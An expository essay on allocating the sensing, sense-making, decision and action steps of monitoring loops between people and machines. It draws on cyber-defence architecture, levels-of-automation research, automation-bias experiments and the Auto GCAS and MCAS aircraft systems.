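# Dividing sensing, sense-making, decision and action between humans and machines

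## The four steps of a monitoring-and-response loop

Many machines and organisations, such as fire alarms, missile batteries, insulin pumps and bank fraud desks, watch for trouble and respond to it. Researchers commonly divide this work into four steps. *Sensing* collects observations of the current state of whatever the system monitors. *Sense-making* turns those observations into an assessment of what is happening. *Decision* selects a response, which may be to do nothing. *Action* carries out that response. The steps form a loop because an action changes what the system monitors, and the next round of sensing has to detect that change.

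A person, a machine, or both together can do each step. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. This definition fits most cases, but it leaves out functions that humans never performed, such as inflating an airbag.

A smoke detector wired to a sprinkler valve can carry out all four steps. Most real sprinkler heads open on heat alone, but the steps are easier to tell apart in the wired version. A sensor in the detector measures the light scattered by particles in the air, which is sensing. A circuit compares the reading with a threshold and treats ten seconds above it as a fire, which is sense-making. The decision comes when a control panel applies the rule that a fire in room 3 calls for water only in room 3. A motor then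 opens the valve, which is the action.

A designer can give any of these steps back to a person without changing the others. If a night watchman smells smoke and breaks the glass of a call point, he does the sensing and sense-making, and the panel still decides and acts. If the detector only rings a bell in the porter's lodge, the porter decides and then opens the valve by hand. A hotel worried about water damage might automate everything except the decision, so that the panel waits for the duty manager to press a button. Sense-making can also be the only human step, as when a guard watching a camera feed judges whether a grey haze comes from a fire or burnt toast, and a single key press sets off the panel.

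### Where the wording comes from

The names of the steps come from American network defence. In 2011 the US Department of Defense introduced Active Cyber Defense, its term for discovering, analysing and mitigating threats to its networks in real time. Herring and Willett developed the idea for the National Security Agency (NSA) in *Active Cyber Defense*. They list sensing, sense-making, decision-making and acting as the main functions, and add two supporting functions, one for passing messages between the tools and one for managing the whole. Their diagram labels the four main functions observe, orient, decide and act, which are the steps of the OODA loop. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed that loop to describe how one side in a fight gets ahead of the other by completing the cycle faster.

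Speed was also a concern in the NSA paper. It uses the deliberately loose term "cyber-relevant time", which ranges from nanoseconds, when two programs contend for one computer's memory, to minutes, when live operators have to think and type. The loop was also meant to work with its steps far apart. In one example, sensing happens in Hawaii, sense-making in Washington, decision at US Cyber Command and action in Europe.

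Their working example, SHARKSEER, is a suite of commercial products at the boundary of a network. Its sensors route live traffic through three kinds of analysis, which look for the behaviour of human intruders, the signatures of known malware, and suspicious files and web addresses. An alert from any of them triggers a response. The machine does all four steps, but its only possible actions are to block a packet of data or let it pass.

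Herring and Willett hold that actions should be "automatable and not inherently automatic", which leaves the owner of the equipment with the final decision on what happens to it. They compare this with an aircraft's autopilot, which the pilot chooses whether to use. An operator who is comfortable with automation switches it on, and the system runs from beginning to end. If any automatic change to the network would be unwelcome, the operator switches it off, and the recommended actions queue up for a person to review, approve and execute.

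The principle settles who chooses the mode but leaves much else open. An operator who turns the switch on approves in advance every action the system will take until someone turns the switch off, including actions nobody had thought of. Herring and Willett warn that a clever adversary may turn badly designed automation against its owner. For example, an attacker could forge traffic that appears to come from a customer, so that the defences cut the customer off.

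Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD), which the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security began in 2014, adopted the four steps. *Toward a Capability-Based Architecture for Cyberspace Defense*, by Done, Willett and colleagues, describes the sequence as a variant of the OODA loop and specifies each step's inputs and outputs. Sensing turns sensor data into "cyber events". Sense-making turns events into alerts, usually with a statement of how certain they are. Decision-making selects a course of action in response to the alerts, and a controller turns that into commands to equipment. The design lets an organisation set how much human approval each course of action needs, instead of using one switch for everything, and write policies that block responses likely to cause collateral damage. Such a limit is an *action envelope* if an accountable person sets it in advance and the machine acts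 within it without asking.

Done and colleagues say the purpose is to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", because analysts who must handle every alert leave many unread. A person is *in the loop* when the machine needs their approval for each action, *on the loop* when they supervise and can veto or halt the machine, and *out of the loop* when they learn of an action afterwards or never. IACD's website uses "on the loop" differently, applying it to defenders who plan and approve responses ahead of time. Someone who approved a response last month and is asleep when the machine carries it out has set limits on what the machine may do, but cannot veto the action.

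### From a list of talents to a scale of levels

The question of how to divide work between people and machines long predates network defence. In a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up eleven statements about what each does better. In *Fitts's list*, as reproduced in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, people are better at storing information for long periods and recalling the right parts, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly to control signals, applying great force smoothly, storing information briefly and erasing it completely, and reasoning deductively. Readers concluded that each job should go to whichever does it better.

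Some entries on the list describe only the machines of 1951; nobody would now call long-term storage a human speciality. A more serious objection, which would apply even to an up-to-date list, is that reassigning part of a job changes the rest of it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, write that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it, and can place new coordination demands on the operator. The porter who used to walk the corridors and knew what they usually smelled like now sits waiting for a bell, and must judge from his chair whether to trust it.

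De Winter and Dodou (2011) found that researchers were still citing the Fitts list after sixty years, despite the criticism of it. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, they argue that the list meets six criteria philosophers of science use to appraise theories, including plausibility and explanatory adequacy. Their argument explains the list's persistence better than it answers the objection, because a plausible account of what humans and machines each do well can still be a poor guide to what happens once the work is divided between them.

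Fitts's list also treats each job as wholly human or wholly mechanical. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) instead proposes ten levels for dividing work between an operator on the surface and a computer on a remotely controlled underwater vehicle. The table below uses the summary of these levels that most later papers copy, with a right-hand column added to show the person's place in the loop.

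| Level | What the machine does | The person is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | in the loop |
| 2 | Offers a full set of possible actions | in the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | in the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one | in the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | in the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | on the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | out of the loop |
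| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | out of the loop |
| 10 | Selects and acts without regard to the person | out of the loop |

The boundary between levels 6 and 7 is less sharp than it looks, because a person can still intervene after the machine has acted. At level 7, a caretaker who is told that the sprinkler has opened can still run to the stopcock to shut off the water.

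According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank meant their scale to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but the original report never set out to give any. A bigger problem for comparing real systems is that nearly every row concerns choosing a response and carrying it out. The scale records almost nothing about whether a person or a machine monitored a room for fire, or which of them concluded that there was one.

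### A level for each step

Parasuraman and colleagues fixed this by giving each of four functions its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The functions are information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. A single system can be highly automated in one function and mostly manual in another. Nuclear engineers arrived at much the same division. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010), written for safety reviews of power plants, names a piece of plant equipment for each function.

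| Step | OODA loop | Parasuraman and colleagues | O'Hara and colleagues | Example in a nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Observe | Information acquisition | Monitoring and detection | Alarm system |
| Sense-making | Orient | Information analysis | Situation assessment | Computerised support system for operators |
| Decision | Decide | Decision and action selection | Response planning | Computer-based procedure that recommends a course of action |
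| Action | Act | Action implementation | Response implementation | Control commands issued in sequence |

The rows do not match perfectly. An alarm, for example, already involves a little sense-making, because somebody had to choose the reading at which it sounds.

Two imagined fire systems show what a single overall level would hide. The first protects an archive of manuscripts, where water does as much harm as fire. Air samplers run in every room, and software works out where the smoke is and what is probably burning. The software shows the archivist the possible responses, and she picks one and opens the valve by hand. The second system protects a ship's engine room. An engineer walks round checking for fire by sight and smell, and uses a handheld heat meter to help her judge. When she pulls a handle, a panel selects which compartments to seal and flood, then does so. The profiles below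 use invented but reasonable scores from 1 to 10.

| Step | Archive | Engine room |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 9 | 1 |
| Sense-making | 8 | 2 |
| Decision | 2 | 8 |
| Action | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

The archive and the engine room have the same average level of automation, but their failures differ. A false alarm in the archive gives the archivist an unnecessary walk; the danger is that she is at lunch when the alarm is real. In the engine room, one mistaken pull floods a compartment that may have people in it. A faulty smoke sensor could not cause this, because the engine room has none. Researchers also use the term *degree of automation*, which rises both with higher levels of automation within a step and with the automation of later steps. The engine room ranks above the archive on this measure because its machinery carries out the action, the step with direct consequences.

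### Control as a separate question

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) rejects the trade-off that all these scales seem to imply, in which the person loses whatever control the machine gains. He criticises the ten levels for teaching designers to pick a point on a line between human control and computer automation, and he sees the same thinking behind the six levels that the US Society of Automotive Engineers adopted for self-driving cars. He would put human control and computer automation on separate axes, so that a device can score high on both. People who use cameras, lifts or powered wheelchairs rely heavily on automation and still think of themselves as operating the device. Surgical robots give surgeons finer control over an incision than their hands would.

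The sprinkler can also be fully automatic in all four steps and still give the caretaker more control than a cruder one with a button to press. The caretaker might be able to set the threshold in each room, take the kitchen off the automatic circuit while the chef sears steaks, see at a glance which valves are open, and close any of them from the front desk.

Shneiderman extends his complaint to Parasuraman and colleagues, arguing that their four stages refine the earlier model but keep full automation as the goal. That seems unfair, since their model's stated purpose is to decide which functions to automate and how far, mainly by considering the effect on human performance. The criticism better fits the ten levels, or what people made of them. Shneiderman also concedes that airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and defensive weapons are exceptions, with high automation and low human control,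 because they act too fast for anyone to intervene. So the level of human control is most easily separated from the level of automation when people have time to use the controls. When they don't, they can exercise control only beforehand, through the design and settings.

### How each step fails

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the ways a control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention can break down. It treats failure to comprehend the situation as a kind of sensing failure. Keeping sense-making separate is useful in practice because its failures need different repairs, as one of the paper's own examples shows. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Its driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to classify her accurately as a pedestrian or to predict her path. A better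 sensor would not have fixed the software's failure to identify her.

Sensing can fail completely, as when a dust sheet covers a smoke detector, or when ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the crew lost control of the aircraft. It can be too coarse, as with a single smoke detector for a long corridor, or a driver without his glasses who sees the lorry but not the child. It can also be biased. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that plans its routes from the data of its timetable app and so hardly counts its elderly passengers.

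Good observations may still lead to a wrong assessment if the threshold or model used to interpret them does not suit the place. For example, steam from a shower may be mistaken for smoke from a fire. Old data can also mislead. A political party that relies on a poll taken before a scandal has accurate figures about a situation that has since changed.

Decisions can go wrong even when the assessment is right. Before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, engineers had correctly identified the danger that cold posed to its O-ring seals, but NASA's managers, under schedule pressure, launched anyway. Chin and colleagues also list rigidity (a driver who sees ice and keeps his speed), paralysis when there are too many options, and feedback, in which a response feeds the condition that triggered it. Feedback can occur in the sprinkler if steam from water on hot metal reaches the detector,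 is detected as more smoke and keeps the valve open. Action can break down, come too late or land in the wrong place, as when the valve has seized, the pipe takes four minutes to fill, or the water falls next door.

Giving a step to a person does not remove these failures. Chin and colleagues describe a person overseeing an assembly process too complex to follow, who predictably ends up doing nothing, although an organisation chart would show that person in control of the machine.

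A fault at any step usually leads to one of two errors: a *miss*, which is a failure to respond to something that was happening, or a *false action*, which is a response to something that was not. O'Hara and colleagues measure the reliability of alarms in the same two ways, and add that it may vary with the context of use, so a detector with an excellent record in bedrooms may be useless above a stove. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false actions. How bad that trade is depends on the later steps, since a false alarm becomes a false action only if no person or machine stops it before it reaches the valve.

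### Four conditions for letting a machine act

Arguments for letting a machine run the loop without asking a human usually rest on some combination of four conditions, each of which can be tested against actual systems.

*Reliable inputs* are observations that are accurate, complete and recent enough, under the conditions of actual use, for the decision that depends on them. To judge recency, Herring and Willett suggest asking how old is too old for an effective decision. The limit is a year for an annual compliance check and seconds for an attack in progress. The claim is that a machine with such inputs can safely act on them. The Tempe collision counts against a strong version of this claim, because detection came in time and the failure was in how the software interpreted it.

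*Narrow scope* refers to limits on the situations in which the machine may act, the actions it may take, and how large, frequent and widespread those actions may be. A system can be narrow in one of these respects and wide in another. For example, a sprinkler panel that can only open valves has a narrow range of actions, but those actions are widespread if it can open every valve in the building at once.

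*Reversibility* describes whether people can undo an action, how quickly they can do so, and how much money or effort it takes. Shneiderman gives the example of trading algorithms, which have caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes, though market managers with adequate logs could often repair the damage afterwards. Reversing a command does not always reverse its effect. For example, the caretaker can close the valve in a second, but the manuscripts will already be wet.

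A *stop control* is a tested means of halting the machine before it does serious harm, and it must work independently of the machine's judgement. O'Hara and colleagues hold as a general principle that personnel should be able to stop automation and take over from it. They also allow for machines that start critical actions without a human command, such as the automatic shutdown of a reactor when its operators have failed to act. The switch described in the NSA paper qualifies as a stop control only if somebody can reach it in time. Nobody can stop an airbag in time, and its action is irreversible, yet few people would want an airbag that needed approval before it deployed. The airbag is therefore a possible counterexample to the claim that all four conditions are necessary.

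## Experiments on operators when machines take over a step

Most automated systems keep a person in reserve, and in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes that person's job harder. Designers automate the parts of a task they understand well enough to specify and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching for trouble and stepping in when the machine cannot cope. These interventions are rare and come when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than the routine work did. Controlling a plant by hand every day also keeps an operator in practice and aware of the plant's condition. An operator who has watched a machine do it for a year has probably lost some of that skill and awareness.

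Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor automated systems well. Even motivated people struggle to concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And if designers give a decision to a computer because it can weigh more variables, and do so faster, than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

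This is mainly an argument about what to expect, and it leaves open which steps are harmful to hand over. A caretaker may lose little by letting a detector monitor the air for him, but a good deal by never opening the sprinkler valve by hand. Since about 1990, researchers have tried to measure such losses by automating different amounts of a task and then making the automation fail.

### Combining 18 experiments

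Researchers expect more automation to improve performance and reduce the operator's workload while it functions, but to do more damage when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base the claim on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them wrote with another colleague.

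Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, which the meta-analysis ranked from lowest to highest, with manual work always at 0. The ranking could not be used to tell whether a system that does much of an early step is more automated than one that does a little of a later step, but none of the 18 experiments made that comparison.

The researchers then ranked the same conditions by result, for example by how well people performed. One condition ranked above another only if the difference was statistically significant; otherwise the two tied. Kendall's tau measures how far two such rankings agree. In the version that corrects for ties, which fits the values published for individual experiments, the formula is

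τ = (C − D) / √(A × P)

C is the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and P is the number that differ in performance. Tau runs from +1 for complete agreement to −1 for complete reversal. In an experiment with three conditions (manual work, a modest aid and an ambitious one), tau is 1 if performance rises with each increase in automation. If both aids improve performance equally over manual work, C is 2, D is 0, A is 3 and P is 2, so tau is 2/√6, or about 0.82.

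The meta-analysis averaged these values across experiments for six kinds of result. One was *situation awareness*, the operator's understanding of what the system is doing and will do next.

| Result | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Main task by hand, after a breakdown | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Secondary task, automation working | 8 | +0.291 | 0.042 |
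| Secondary task, after a breakdown | 3 | 0 | not tested |
| Workload as operators rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

The benefit of automation while it works is well supported. The harm after a breakdown is much less so, because only nine experiments measured it and only five of those found that it grew with automation. The tests were also one-tailed, so they looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, and neither the result after a breakdown nor the one for situation awareness would then be below the usual threshold of 0.05. Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a significant delay of one second counts the same as a delay of one minute.

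The figure for situation awareness needs particular care because only some experiments questioned people about the state of the system. Others inferred a loss of awareness from mistakes, such as following wrong advice, so the loss of awareness cannot independently explain those mistakes.

The best-known finding is that automation becomes dangerous when it starts to select actions as well as analyse information. Six of the experiments compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected actions. In these, average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep the state of the system in mind, much as people remember words they have produced better than words they have read. On this view, a designer who expects people to take over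 should leave them at least part of the decision and the action. Slides on the US National Academies website similarly advise supporting diagnosis rather than decision-making, but warn that this gives up some of the benefit of automation.

The figure of −0.90 is less certain than it appears because only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown. Those two experiments, with taus of −0.816 and −1, came from the same research group in Berlin. In the experiment with a tau of −0.816, the harm appeared at a different point.

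### An aid that is right until it is wrong

For *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system ran automatically until a fault occurred. A student then had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected equipment by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took.

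Of four groups of 14 students, one worked without help and three had an aid that diagnosed the fault. One group's aid only gave the diagnosis, another's also listed the necessary actions, and the third's carried them out once the student confirmed. Everyone worked by hand for the first block, which lasted 40 minutes. The aided groups then had their aid for three blocks and worked without it in the fifth. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check each diagnosis. The aid was wrong once, at the end of the fourth block.

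While the aids worked, the aided students diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with 91% for the unaided group. Students with the most automated aid took 21 seconds to order the right repair, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two aided groups. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, so the difference came from how quickly students accepted them. Students with the most automated aid also skipped more of the laborious checks that the hardest faults required.

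When the aids were removed, no group had become worse at diagnosis, but the groups differed in how well they controlled the equipment. Students who had carried out the repairs themselves were better at keeping oxygen within its target range in the fifth block than in the first, while those whose aid had done the repairs for them were slightly worse. The difference was barely significant, and two hours with an aid cannot reproduce years of disuse. Still, the decline was in the step that the machine had done for the students, as Bainbridge's argument predicts. Students whose aid chose the actions but left them to carry the actions out showed no such decline. In this experiment, the harm began when the machine went from choosing actions to carrying them out, one step later than in the meta-analysis.

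When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, it misled 43% of the students whose aid only diagnosed, 50% of those whose aid also recommended actions and 36% of those whose aid carried them out. The differences between these groups were not significant. Among students without an aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly. Leaving the decision and the action to the students therefore did not protect them from the aid's error in sense-making.

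Psychologists use two overlapping terms for this. *Complacency* is monitoring or checking an automated process too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which can lead people to follow wrong advice. Complacency explains only some of these errors. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped a necessary check, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit, whereas those who missed it spent as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right.

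Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in, so they tested 88 more, all using the most automated aid. This time they stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students accepted it. Six of them had not checked everything. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had looked at, and three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far below normal. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. So a log showing that someone opened the relevant readings is poor evidence that they checked the answer.

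Half of these students had seen the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Two of those 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen an early mistake. The early mistake also lowered students' trust, which recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking almost everything. Letting people see the machine fail during training is one of the few easy remedies with experimental support. Watching what people do is more informative than asking whether they trust the machine. According to the National Academies slides, people under a heavy workload use automation they distrust, and people who enjoy a task ignore automation even when they trust it.

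Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether advice on what to do misleads people more than a diagnosis does. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. One aid told the pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid had recommended a response. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation. This supports leaving the last step to the pilot, though the finding is about alertness, not recovery from a failure.

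In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which used an earlier version of the life-support simulation, students with the more automated aid even managed better by hand after a breakdown. Their aid acted unless they vetoed the action within a fixed time, while the other students' aid only gave advice. Students with the more automated aid had also spent more time checking its diagnoses, possibly because agreeing quickly would not have let them finish sooner, which left the waiting time free for checking. If that is right, the time a design allows for checking may matter as much as who formally makes the decision.

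### The dispute over the nuclear simulator

Only three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used experts, and most of the rest used students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the lumberjack effect would hold for professionals doing realistic work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they tested it on crews of licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which models a whole nuclear plant.

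The automation was a computerised procedure system, which guides a crew through a written procedure and, at higher settings, carries out more of the steps itself. Eight crews worked at four degrees of automation, the lowest being manual. They began by testing the plant's pressure-relief valves, one of which stuck open. Another disturbance, followed by an automatic reactor shutdown, made the stuck valve a problem again, and the crew had to shut a second valve to stop the plant from losing coolant.

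More automation neither made crews handle the failure worse nor reduced their workload. Their situation awareness improved, contrary to the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning measured situation awareness after each run by asking operators how important various plant readings had been and comparing their answers with experts' answers.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the valve had failed rather than the procedure system. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support disappears or gives wrong instructions, and a system that keeps helping people with faults might well make them better at handling faults. They also objected to the measure of awareness, because an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether gains there came with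 losses when automation failed. Eight crews might also be too few to reveal a difference. Finally, Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' reports that staying in the loop became harder as automation increased.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusions. They had a good answer on sample size, because they had added data from two more scenarios, which raised the statistical power to 0.94 (a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size), and still found no effect on response time or task performance. They have since suggested that the operators' complaints may reflect unfamiliarity with new equipment. That is possible, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from a real difficulty in staying involved.

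The argument resumed with *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), in which Skraaning and Jamieson complained that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. In most experiments, an automated function stops working without explanation, but in several aviation accidents the automation was running as designed on bad data from a sensor. Fifteen commentaries followed. One critic of the nuclear study conceded that its stuck valve was a realistic failure, since the automated procedure could not continue past it, but argued that crews would have expected trouble after the first stuck valve and that a questionnaire at the end could not show what they had known when it mattered. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that, even on later runs, crews had varied widely in whether and when they found the solution.

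The critic also cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. In 58% of them, pilots had lost track of the situation. The list shows that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but not that more automation makes it more frequent, because the list omits every flight on which the crew noticed the failure and recovered. Another commentator objected to both sides that automation fails at random in most experiments, so participants learn only how often it fails. Operators in aviation and defence learn the conditions in which it is likely to fail and can prepare for them. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate the danger for experienced operators. But experiments include several failures in one session, and people detect later failures better than the first, so the results may understate the danger of a machine that fails once in five years.

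Jamieson and Skraaning argue more broadly that degree of automation may not be a usable measure in real work. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they describe trying to check how experts had classified six nuclear scenarios as high or low in automation. They counted how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often operators stepped in. Depending on how they combined the counts, they could justify almost any classification. A designer choosing between two real control rooms would have the same trouble. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they question whether guidance for designers should depend on such a scale.

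Jamieson and Skraaning also list six studies in realistic settings, including two of their own, and none shows worse performance after a failure as automation increases. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because one study had six participants and another had three in each condition. The method records any non-significant difference as no relation, so small studies tend to show no relation. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, most participants in one of their own studies were engineers, not licensed operators.

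Given this dispute, we can't claim as a general law that every increase in automation makes failures worse. Nor is there good evidence that the danger begins specifically at the decision step. It is plausible that people get worse at actions they no longer perform, and some modest experimental evidence supports this. The nuclear experiment reveals little about the effects of wrong advice, because the procedure system never gave its crews a false diagnosis. In the experiments that did test wrong advice, many people followed it, including some who had the correct information on their screens.

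### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Recent work on AI advice finds the same weakness in trained professionals. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the rest. Because the comparison group had sound advice, the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, and it does not show how the doctors would have done alone.

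Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that AI decision-making tools often automate the reasoning their designers meant them to support. The person then passively supervises conclusions reached by someone or something else. An obvious remedy is to have people write down their own judgement before they see the machine's.

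*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of interrupting quick agreement with an AI's advice on 199 people. The designs made people decide before seeing the advice, made them wait for it, or showed it only on request. Together, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations from the AI did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which suggests that busy staff would look for ways round them.

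Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested more directly whether it matters when people see a machine's advice. They had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, either seeing its findings from the start or recording a provisional reading first. Radiologists who recorded a reading before seeing the findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a judgement first seems to have made them more attached to their own answer without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

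Whether it helps operators to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose an AI tool reads 95 X-rays out of 100 correctly, and recording her own reading first leads a radiologist to reject two of the tool's five errors and six of its correct readings. Even if her readings correct both errors, she has made six new ones. The routine could still be worthwhile if each of the two was a missed tumour and each of the six only meant an unnecessary second scan. It also requires her to see the X-ray itself, because if she receives only the tool's written summary, any judgement she records before reading it is a guess.

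## Two aircraft systems that take the controls, Auto GCAS and MCAS

People can check a machine's answer only if they are conscious and have time to think. Two aircraft systems skip that check and carry out all four steps of the loop without the pilot's approval. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls F-16 fighters up when they are about to hit the ground, and the US Air Force credits it with saving 12 pilots. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed down the nose of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

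Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation barely distinguish Auto GCAS from MCAS, since both systems acted first and left the pilot to intervene afterwards. They differed in the quality of their inputs, the limits on what they could do, and how easily a pilot could stop or undo what the system did.

### How Auto GCAS works

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Between 1992 and 2004, the US Air Force had 34 such accidents with F-16s, which killed 24 people (Fabara, 2012). Most collision avoidance systems of the time sounded a warning and relied on the pilot to respond, so they could not help a pilot who was unconscious. Whitcomb and colleagues argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (2011) that accidents would not fall much further without a system that took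 control, flew the aircraft clear and then returned control to the pilot.

In *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (2009), Mark Skoog, who managed the project at NASA, describes a system that needs no extra sensors. It takes the aircraft's position and motion from equipment already on board, and the height of the terrain from a digital map stored on a cartridge. It uses these to calculate where the ground should be instead of detecting it.

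Sense-making consists of two calculations and a comparison. One calculation reduces the terrain to a simple outline by scanning the part of the map that the aircraft could reach, sorting the points by distance and keeping the highest at each distance. The other predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull at five times the force of gravity (5 g) and a climb. This prediction allows for the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust. The software also estimates the uncertainty in the outline and the path, then calculates how close the path would come to the terrain.

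A simplified calculation shows why the software predicts a path instead of acting at a fixed height. An aircraft pulling n g at speed v follows an arc with a radius of roughly

r = v² / ((n − 1) × g)

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. Pulling out of a dive at angle γ costs it a height of r × (1 − cos γ). At 250 metres per second and 5 g, the radius is about 1,600 metres.

| | 30-degree dive | 60-degree dive |
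|---|---|---|
| Height lost in a one-second roll | 125 m | 215 m |
| Height lost in the pull | 215 m | 800 m |
| Last usable moment, height above flat ground | 340 m | 1,015 m |

A system that always acted at 1,015 metres would keep interrupting pilots who were flying low on purpose, but lowering that fixed height to 340 metres would not prevent a crash in the steeper dive.

Auto GCAS does nothing until the last usable moment. An autopilot then takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up, and the pilot gets control back once the aircraft is out of danger. The pilot can override the system, according to Defence Blog. A disoriented pilot can also choose to start a recovery.

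### Why preventing collisions comes third

Skoog gives three design rules in order of priority. First, the system must do no harm, so it may move the aircraft only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make things worse. Second, it must not impede the pilot's mission. Third, it must prevent collisions.

That order follows from the harm each kind of error can do. If Auto GCAS fails to prevent a crash, the pilot is no worse off than in an F-16 without it. A false pull-up could throw the aircraft into the path of another in its formation or ruin an attack, and after a few of those, pilots would want the system switched off. So the software checks its data before it commands a recovery and again before it carries one out, and if the data are doubtful, it does not intervene. This reasoning assumes that pilots fly no more riskily because they have the system. If they come to rely on it, a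 failure to intervene will do more harm than the designers assumed.

Pilots resisted Auto GCAS at first because they did not want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts, according to a profile of Skoog by the Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US public servants. The system saved its first life within weeks of installation, which changed many minds.

By 2009 developers had been working on Auto GCAS technology for 22 years with an experimental F-16. More than 40 pilots had evaluated it in over 2,500 automatic recoveries, and in 1995 it had saved the test aircraft. For the final tests, Skoog's team planned runs at speeds from 200 knots to the maximum, in dives of up to 90 degrees, with the aircraft upright and inverted. They simulated every run over smooth terrain before flying it.

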